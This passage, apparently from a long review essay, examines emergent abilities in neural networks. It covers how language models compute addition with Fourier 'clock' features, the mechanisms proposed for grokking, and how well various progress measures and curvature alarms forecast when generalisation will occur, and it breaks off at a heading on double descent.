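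Du and colleagues rescored the two exam collections using the probability that the model gave to the right option. This probability changes smoothly, so a threshold produced by all-or-nothing marking should have disappeared, but the threshold stayed where it was. The Brier score, for which lower is better, did improve before the threshold. But as Du and colleagues point out, it can improve while the model only learns to spread its guesses evenly. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of 0.25, and does worse if it favours one option. In their models, the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Perhaps some of LaMDA's smooth improvement was of this kind too.

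A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the loss follows a scaling law with an irreducible part $L_\infty$, and the ability appears when the loss falls below $\eta$, then the smallest model that has the ability, for a fixed amount of training text, has

$$N^{*} = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters, where $N_0$ and $\alpha$ (positive here) come from fitting the scaling law. A developer could use this to calculate when an ability will appear, but only if $\eta$ is known, and Du and colleagues found it by watching models cross it.

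Their results apply to arithmetic only indirectly. They didn't test plain addition, and they scored the word problems by exact match alone. The figure of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to GPT-3. Scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than leaping suddenly, though anyone extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still have missed the rise.

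Real thresholds may also come from limits on what a network can compute. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the view that emergence is a mirage, and the result does show that some abilities have a true threshold. But developers choose the number of layers before training, so anyone who had worked out the minimum would know in advance which models were too shallow.

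### How language models add

Researchers have since looked inside language models to find out how they do sums, and found what looks more like a collection of partial methods than a single procedure for addition. This gives less reason to expect the ability to switch on abruptly than if a model had either the complete procedure or none at all.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In the one it examined most closely, about 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One, for example, becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. For 226 − 68, several such rules each raise the probability of 158 slightly,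 and together they make it the most likely answer. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, so the other rules partly made up for the loss.

They also examined saved copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in training. The rules accumulated gradually and did not replace an earlier method. This is only weak evidence against a sudden change, because the earliest copy they examined was the first that was already good at arithmetic, so they did not study the period in which the ability first appeared.

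*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that models represent numbers with repeating patterns. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 percent of new problems right. When it added 15 and 93, some of its components favoured all numbers near 108, while others favoured all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Only 108 met all these criteria. The same network was less accurate when trained on addition starting from random weights, but it reached perfect accuracy when the researchers also gave it the number representations that GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text.

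A model of GPT-2's size can therefore add almost perfectly if trained to. The GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 13 billion parameters were large enough for addition, at least for numbers this small. They evidently lacked either enough practice or the ability to learn from the little arithmetic in ordinary text. Greater scale helped with that, but better data can too. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama3.1-8B, which has fewer parameters than the 13-billion GPT-3 model, gets 98.0 percent of sums of numbers below 100 right. The GPT-3 model got about half right, though with different prompts.

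Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by combining angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. A model represents a number $a$ partly by the pairs

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

which give the position of the hand on dials that go round once every $T$ numbers. On the dial with $T = 10$, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. To add 7 and 8, the model turns the hand by 252 degrees and then by 288. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of 15. The other dials, along with a component that simply grows with the number, settle the rest of the answer. When the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of a number with values calculated from this formula, it largely kept its ability to add.

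The rules of thumb and the clock may be two descriptions of the same neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, each of which computes the sum on one dial. The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When it named the wrong month, it had often added correctly, so judging it only by its answers about months would underestimate its arithmetic. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant internal state from these questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

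*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest link between a smooth process inside a model and an all-or-nothing answer. Wen and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, add three ten-digit numbers at a time. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to estimate the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 14/10 + 11/100, or 1.51, to the hundreds column. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column itself adds up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model represents something close to the 1.51, with some noise, and then rounds it. If the true value is 1.51, the estimate can be off by a fair amount without changing the carry, but if the true value is 1.98, a small overestimate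 changes the carry and makes the digit wrong.

If that noise shrinks steadily as models grow, accuracy per digit will rise smoothly and exact match more steeply. But Wen and colleagues studied only one model in detail, so they don't show how the noise depends on scale. A better internal representation also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model that was given a clearer internal code for the last digit of a sum. Its exact-match accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than it had trained on.

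### Grading the case

The improvement in three-digit addition was large by any standard. How sudden it was depends mostly on how answers are scored and on what happens between 13 and 175 billion parameters, where no models were tested.

The largest GPT-3 model's large improvement in addition over the 13-billion-parameter model was *foreseeable with the means of the time*. The smaller model already solved half of the two-digit problems, and OpenAI could have counted its correct digits on the longer ones. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of the improvement, so it was unpredicted. The score of 80 percent was *foreseeable only with later means*, if at all. A forecast made with the tools of 2020 would have had a range of about 45 points, which later methods for predicting task scores might have narrowed.

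The way models add was also *foreseeable only with later means*, and even then only in part. Researchers first described the clock method in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as hours do, and that work led Kantamneni and Tegmark to look for it in language models. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama handles months of the year with the dials it uses for ordinary decimal numbers, although it would have been natural to expect a dial with 12 positions.

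## What happens inside a network that groks?

Researchers understand grokking (the long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right) better than the other cases on Steinhardt's list because it occurs in networks small enough to reverse-engineer. In the best-studied network, the ability to generalise developed gradually over thousands of training steps while test scores hardly changed.

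### Division by remainders

Most grokking experiments use modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. Division reverses multiplication. Because 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves 3, dividing 3 by 5 gives 2. The answers look erratic to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Dividing 3, 4 and 5 by 5, for instance, gives 2, 5 and 1.

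*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11. The network fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half, which is the delay that Steinhardt cites.

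In most of their experiments, the researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and stopped after 100,000 steps. For the famous run, they switched weight decay off and allowed a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

The delay also depends on the amount of data. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together. On a task about rearranging five objects, when the training set held 25 to 30 percent of the problems, each percentage point removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Compounded over five points, the delay becomes five to eight times as long. On one of the more complicated formulas, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95 percent of the problems.

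The thousandfold delay is therefore real, but it is an extreme case, and the experimenters could adjust the length of the delay. The rise in accuracy was also more gradual than it looks on the usual chart, which has a logarithmic axis. It lasted from about step 100,000 to about step one million, or nine tenths of the whole run.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan, Steinhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, each of which took a single step. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but test accuracy took about 10,000 epochs to approach 100 percent.

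The trained network uses the clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models. To add $a$ and $b$, it does the following.

1. It represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same for $b$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the hand goes round the dial as $a$ runs from 0 to 113.
2. It combines the two rotations. With $A$ standing for $w_k a$ and $B$ for $w_k b$, it relies on the identities
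$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$
3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, using a third identity of the same kind. The score is 1 if $c$ is right and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and favours the candidate with the highest total.

The network needs no separate step to wrap around, because a full turn returns the hand to its starting point. Modulo 7, each unit on the dial with $k = 1$ is a seventh of a turn, so adding 5 and 4 moves the hand nine sevenths of a turn, to 2. On the dial with $k = 3$, each unit is three sevenths of a turn. The two dials score the seven possible answers to 5 + 4 as follows.

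| Candidate answer | Score for $k=1$ | Score for $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The right answer leads the runner-up by 0.38 on either dial alone, but by 1.60 when the two scores are added, because the dials favour different wrong answers. Combining frequencies matters more when there are 113 candidates. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right one, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

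Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The researchers checked that it depended on them by deleting parts of its output and measuring the loss again. The loss rose significantly when they deleted any one of the five, and fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything except the five, so the rest was noise. They also removed the ten directions in the network's internal activity that carry the five sines and cosines. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing blindly among 113 answers.

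Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, learned the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks. Knowing the method in advance would not have been enough to predict which frequencies a given network would use.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track memorisation and the rotation method separately through the training run. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation. They used the two measures to divide the run into three phases.

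| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; the weights shrink sharply |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing memorised answers with a general method, but neither the training nor the test loss curve showed it. Test performance improved only when weight decay removed the memorised part, which had been adding noise to the answers on new pairs. A gradual change inside this network therefore produced the sharp change in behaviour called grokking. However, the researchers found the key frequencies by examining the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when the sharp change will come.

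The researchers also tested when the delay disappears. When trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs, the network generalised at once, but with 10 or 20 percent it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. A network trained to add five-digit numbers, with new problems at every step, showed no gap between training and test loss, though it still learned some digits of the answer suddenly. Limiting the network to 700 problems produced a gap. So abrupt learning can occur without delayed generalisation, and only the delay depends on a shortage of data.

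### Why generalisation comes late

The three phases describe what happened but don't explain why a network that already gets every training example right should change at all. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that the general method is cheaper. With weight decay, training minimises

$$\text{loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

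where $\lVert\theta\rVert$, the weight norm, measures the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Even at perfect accuracy, a network can lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The best compromise is whichever method gives the most confidence for a given size of weights. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a circuit that has the rule needs no more. Above some critical size of training set the general circuit is therefore cheaper, and if it is also slower to learn, the network groks.

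Varma and colleagues derived two new effects from this account before looking for them. The first, which they call *ungrokking*, should occur when a network that has already generalised continues training on a small part of the same data. Memorising is now more efficient than using the rule, so the network should forget the rule, even though it gets every example right. Test accuracy did fall from 100 percent to near zero once the training set was below a certain size, and, as predicted, that size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second effect, *semi-grokking*, is a late rise to middling accuracy when the two circuits are evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, though the theory allows for semi-grokking without requiring it.

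Ungrokking is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because few people would have expected it without the theory. But the theory relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' famous run used none. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else in training has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another technique that discourages memorising, but their standard run ended at epoch 40,000, well before the point at which Power and colleagues' network began to generalise.

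Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, concentrate on the size of the weights. In their account, a network can fit its training data at any weight norm above a certain minimum, but it generalises well only near a particular value $w_c$. A network that starts with a larger norm $w_0$ quickly finds a solution that fits the training data, and then weight decay of strength $\gamma$ slowly shrinks its weights. The time until it generalises is about

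$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

so halving the weight decay should double the wait. On modular addition this held over roughly two orders of magnitude. On images of handwritten digits it held over a narrower range, and networks with very little weight decay generalised sooner than predicted.

Liu and colleagues used the same idea to both induce and suppress grokking. They started with unusually large weights and used little data to induce it in networks that classified handwritten digits, sorted film reviews and predicted a property of molecules, though the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic. When they held the weight norm at a small constant value, a network learning modular addition generalized with almost no delay.

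The size of the weights cannot be the whole explanation either. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network on addition modulo 23 with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights were growing. They attribute the delay to a late start in learning features, the internal quantities from which a network computes its output. At first the network is "lazy", and its output $f$ for an input $x$ follows

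$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

where $w$ stands for the current weights and $w_0$ for the starting ones. The network is then just reweighting the features it began with, which can be enough to fit the training set but not to generalise. Later it enters the "rich" phase, in which the features themselves change to suit the task.

If this is right, anything that prolongs the lazy phase should prolong the delay. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant prolongs that phase, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. Kumar and colleagues found that increasing this constant lengthened the delay and reducing it made grokking vanish, in both Nanda and colleagues' transformer and Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks. In the digit networks they did this without changing the starting weight norm, which suggests that large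 initial weights matter mainly because they make a network lazy. But Kumar and colleagues give no formula for when the change will come.

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution and a slow drift towards the rich one, and says weight decay can trigger or speed up the change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar.

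### Larger models and other methods

All three accounts involve a fast way to fit the data and a slow way to generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately by timing how long small transformers took to learn modular division and to memorise random answers, which have no rule to learn. Larger models memorised faster. Smaller models generalised without delay, even some with enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise the data. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

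Song and Ye fitted formulas to both times, using moduli up to 139, and extrapolated to larger moduli. The formulas implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the model sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. So grokking can appear when the model is made larger and disappear when the modulus, and with it the training set, is made larger.

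Systems other than neural networks also grok. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found delayed generalisation in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new cases from their similarity to known ones. They also produced it in linear regression, so grokking evidently doesn't require anything as elaborate as adding by rotation. The linear regression set-up was contrived, though, with two training points, three misleading inputs and starting weights that almost ignored the useful input. In their classification tests with both methods, the delay disappeared when they removed the penalty for complexity.

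### Does it happen in language models?

Pretraining offers poor conditions for grokking because a language model trains on an enormous amount of text, most of it about once. By 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of grokking in large language models.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that grokking does happen in language model pretraining, but piecemeal. They examined ten copies of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, saved during pretraining, and counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stable. They found no single moment at which the model generalised. But when they paired groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

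This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which partly builds in a jump in each group's accuracy. They also fine-tuned each copy before testing it. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the effect. They also object that Li and colleagues defined grokking by training loss, with no held-out data.

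Muckatira and colleagues ran a cleaner test using grammar. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and checked whether each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They then split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. In five of the six grammatical patterns that met their criteria, the main model reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on pairs with familiar phrases than on pairs with unfamiliar ones. Splitting the same pairs at random rarely produced a lag that large.

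The models therefore learned to handle familiar phrases before they could apply the same grammar to new ones. But the researchers had selected patterns that the models learned within the first 2,000 steps, and they saved copies of the models only every 100 steps. So the longest delay they could have measured was twentyfold, compared with the thousandfold delay in modular division.

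## Can grokking be forecast before it shows?

Once a network has grokked, researchers can go back through saved copies of it and find the general method forming long before test scores improved. Forecasting is harder because the forecaster has to say during the run, from what she can measure at that point, whether and when the scores will rise. Some of the networks she watches will never generalise, so a signal that precedes every jump is of little use if it also appears in those networks.

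### Steady progress behind a flat curve

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) give the clearest account of how a network can improve without any visible sign, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks on sparse parity, a task in which the input is a string of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network is not told which $k$ matter. For example, if there are five values and only the second and fourth matter, the string (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1) has the label (−1) × (−1) = +1.

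A partly correct guess about which values matter is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. Someone who thinks the second and third values matter will be right on exactly half of all strings, and so will someone who picks the first and fifth. If 3 of 50 values matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and every wrong set gives 50 percent accuracy.

Many kinds of network solved the problem anyway, typically after a long period at chance followed by a rapid fall in error. The evidence suggests that they weren't searching at random until they got lucky. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of a small version, and none succeeded unusually early, as some would have if the search were random. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

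The explanation lies in the gradient, which tells training how to adjust each weight. Take a single unit that adds up the five values, each multiplied by a weight of 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training rewards outputs that agree with the label $y$, the average gradient for the weight on value $x_i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(x_1+\dots+x_5>0)\,\big]$$

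where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If $x_i$ matters, it is already a factor of $y$, and multiplying by it again cancels it (its square is 1). That leaves a product of $k-1$ values. If $x_i$ doesn't matter, the result is a product of $k+1$ values. The sign of the total correlates more strongly with the shorter product. In the example the two averages are 0.1875 and −0.0625, so the first training step raises the two weights that matter and slightly lowers the other three. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size, here 0.125, a Fourier gap. This unit is too simple to compute the label, but its first gradient already identifies the right values.

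Training then amplifies the difference, and the amplification speeds up. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own group of values with one relevant value per group. If all the weights start at 1, each relevant weight $w$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}$$

For $k = 3$, each doubling of the relevant weight takes half as long as the one before. In a group of 100 values, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise of about 10 to the sum, and the relevant weight takes nine tenths of the total training time to reach 10. Loss and accuracy depend on the final output, where noise outweighs the relevant values for most of the run. Barak and colleagues proved that for $k \ge 3$ and large groups, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49 percent.

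The largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value increases during the flat period, and it can be measured without knowing the answer. It shows that the network is making progress, but not when the flat period will end.

### What restricted loss cannot do

Nanda and colleagues applied the idea of hidden progress to modular addition. Their restricted loss gives an early sign of grokking, but only in hindsight, because computing it requires the finished network's key frequencies.

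Another of their measures avoids this problem by tracking how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those turn out to be. But it rose sharply only during the final phase, when test loss was already falling, so it would have given little warning. They therefore had no way to predict the timing, and they note that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

Steinhardt, who made the most explicit argument from past surprises, co-authored that paper and suggested framing it around progress measures. He was therefore also looking for ways to predict future surprises.

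### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

An early attempt to forecast grokking used only the training loss. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during the first 400 steps and compared this with test accuracy after 10,000 steps. In one run, the network had memorised its training examples by step 300 and generalised around step 7,000, so a reliable sign at step 400 would have given thousands of steps of warning.

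There is little evidence that early oscillation is a reliable sign. Notsawo and colleagues compared a heat map of early oscillation with one of final accuracy and noted that they look alike, but this doesn't show how often a prediction would be wrong. They also observed that high learning rates can increase oscillation without producing generalisation. Because the heat maps compare different training settings, the oscillation may reveal little beyond the settings the experimenter chose. The method predicts only whether a network will generalise, and it counts every network that does so as grokking, even if there was no delay.

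For timing, they fitted a curve to finished runs on modular addition. With $r$ percent of all the possible problems in the training set, the network generalised at about step

$$t = 1.09\times10^{15}\, r^{-7.73} + 1{,}443$$

This gives about 5,600 steps at 30 percent and 97,000 at 20 percent. A curve like this is useful for deciding how long to wait before giving up on a run, but its prediction is the same for every seed.

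### Curvature as an alarm

A later alarm is based on the shape of the loss around the current weights. Suppose a network trains on batch A and then batch B, while an identical copy trains on B and then A. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, both end up with the same weights. If the loss curves, they can end up apart. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the distance between them:

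$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two sets of weights, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches, and $\eta$ is the step size. Xu's alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds both 20 and ten times its value at the start of training.

Xu tested this on four arithmetic operations that networks grok, with three seeds each. The alarm preceded generalisation in all 12 runs, by 600 to 1,600 steps in runs that took roughly 2,000 to 3,500 steps. But $D$ also rose 30- to 50-fold on two harder formulas that the networks never generalised on. In the runs that did generalise, it eventually rose at least 513-fold, but the two groups' curves overlap early in training, and Xu acknowledges that the separation is apparent only in retrospect. A stricter threshold could have removed these false alarms,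 but the warning would have come later, and the experimenter would have needed the finished runs to know where to set the threshold.

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu then applied the alarm to two other tasks. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm preceded generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in at least 14 of the 15 Dyck runs. On the slowest runs it came within the first 5 percent of training, which Xu describes as a warning window of more than 95 percent.

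An alarm that early says little about when the jump will come. Runs with the same learning rate and different seeds show the problem:

| Task and learning rate | Step of the alarm | Step of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

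The alarm went off at the same step in two SCAN runs, but one took four times as long as the other to generalise. In the three Dyck runs, the earlier the alarm went off, the later the model generalised.

Xu also fitted a formula for the warning time on SCAN, $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network generalises. A forecaster can't use it directly, because $t$ is what she is trying to predict. The formula also fails on long runs. When $t$ is above about 39,000 steps, it gives a warning time longer than $t$, and for the slowest run, which generalised at step 115,000, it gives about 140,000 steps.

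### A forecasting test with false alarms counted

Howe has run the most demanding tests so far. The main results, described earlier, are about the formation of induction heads in small language models. Howe first developed the method on 466 grokking runs, where the results were much more mixed.

Howe allowed each forecaster one alarm per run, based only on measurements up to that point. A forecaster could raise false alarms in at most 5 percent of the runs that never generalised, and Howe chose the thresholds without looking at the test runs.

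The rules worked well for networks classifying handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay between memorising and generalising. It raised no false alarms on networks that had learned a structure that was wrong for generalising. Howe then registered predictions for new runs, including some that held the weight norm at a value not used in the earlier runs. The median warning was 18,000 steps, against a target of 5,200.

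On modular arithmetic, the original setting for grokking, no forecaster met the 5 percent limit. Howe had included networks that developed the right internal structure but still could not generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump.

Even the digit forecaster was fragile. Howe developed it on ordinary runs, then tested it on runs where an intervention had changed the time of generalisation, in some cases by a factor of about 100. The warning time collapsed. The intervention had disturbed the measurements that had prevented false alarms, such as the weight norm. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms. The best fix, which combined this kind of probe with a range of weight norms that earlier research had found to allow generalisation, gave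 12,400 steps of warning and missed no runs. Thresholds tuned on digits didn't work on arithmetic, or vice versa.

One failure shows why testing on new runs matters. A probe that needed no knowledge of the correct answers gave 34,200 steps of warning on the first set of test runs. In Howe's preregistered test on new runs, it raised false alarms. It had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had intervened in.

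The tests on induction heads went better, but they were small. After finding that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, Howe predicted that induction would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This held in all 5 runs at a new learning rate, but a rule that is right only 70 percent of the time would pass that test about one time in six. The earlier result of 10 out of 10 is stronger, since the same rule would achieve it only about 3 percent of the time. The best version of the alarm never went off in 33 runs that Howe designed so that induction couldn't form, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an independent body.

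### A task with almost no warning

Progress measures can also fail when the researcher knows the correct rule. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to detect whether two numbers between 0 and 47 have the same parity (both odd or both even). In their main example, the network fitted its training set by epoch 375 but took until about epoch 9,600 to reach 95 percent accuracy on new pairs.

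Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to this task by keeping only the part of the output that matches the true rule. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did. The measures inspired by Barak and colleagues were no better at forecasting grokking. The weights' distance from their starting values levelled off early in training, and the feature that represents the rule grew only when test loss fell.

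Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change. They copied the network at many points in training, raised or lowered each copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the copy generalised. Early in training, the effects showed no consistent pattern. From about 4,000 epochs before generalisation, more weight decay consistently made the copies generalise sooner, and less made them generalise later. This suggests that the network was already on course to generalise while its test accuracy was still at chance. But Lin and Wang could see the pattern only by training the copies until they generalised, so it can't be used to forecast the original run.

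The runs Lin and Wang studied were also unusual. Of 1,000 networks that differed only in their seed, 177 reached 95 percent test accuracy. Lin and Wang selected those with a long flat period and a steep rise, so restricted loss may give more warning in the others. The low success rate also matters when judging a forecaster, because always predicting "no generalisation" would have been right 82 percent of the time.

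Some internal changes come after the jump. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) estimated how many independent directions a network uses to represent numbers. This count kept falling for 10,000 steps or more after the network had generalised. Truong contrasts it with Sivasankar's measure of how well the network's Fourier components work together, which reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. On a new task, a researcher wouldn't know in advance which quantities change before grokking and which change after it.

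### Forecasting in large models

With modular addition, the researcher knows the task, can check every answer, and can find the solution in a fully trained network. A developer training a large language model may have none of these advantages. Howe points out that, unlike induction heads, most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor to track.

A signal that doesn't depend on the task, such as Xu's curvature measure, would avoid this problem. But a language model learns many things at once, and a rise in curvature wouldn't show which one was about to appear or whether it was dangerous.

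The other obstacle is that a leading developer trains its largest model only once, whereas Howe had 30 networks for calibrating the alarm. In OLMo-2, a published language model from the Allen Institute for AI, Howe found that the precursor of induction was present after 1 billion training tokens, while the ability itself was absent then but present by 21 billion. The precursor did come first, but with only one run and so wide a gap between the two observations, nobody can check a forecast of when the ability would appear.

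Howe proposes building a library of models that cannot acquire the ability in question, either because developers have removed the relevant training data or because the architecture rules it out. Testing the alarm on these models would show how often it goes off falsely. Developers could do this at small scale, but they would then have to show that the alarm still works on a model thousands of times larger. Howe's thresholds didn't carry over even from digits to arithmetic.

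The warning might also come only shortly before the ability does. For induction heads, it typically came 84 percent of the way through the training that preceded their appearance. If an ability appeared on day 50 of a training run, the same timing would put the warning on day 42. Eight days is enough to pause the run and test the model if someone has already decided what to test for.

### Grading grokking

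No known public prediction of grokking predates its discovery. The general effect was *foreseeable only with later means*, because theories of why generalisation can lag behind memorising came afterwards. Ungrokking was *foreseen*, since Varma and colleagues used one of these theories to predict it before it was observed.

Whether a given combination of data, model size and weight decay will produce a delay was also *foreseeable only with later means*, by fitting curves to other runs. These curves work best on tasks where most seeds behave alike, and would have been little help with Lin and Wang's parity-matching networks.

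The grade for predicting when the jump will happen in an individual run depends on the task. For handwritten digits, the timing was *foreseeable only with later means*, and the forecast could be made with more than half of the delay remaining. For modular arithmetic, it remains *not foreseeable without running the system*, at least by any method that has also kept false alarms low on networks that look ready to generalise but never do.

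## Did classical learning theory fail to anticipate double descent?

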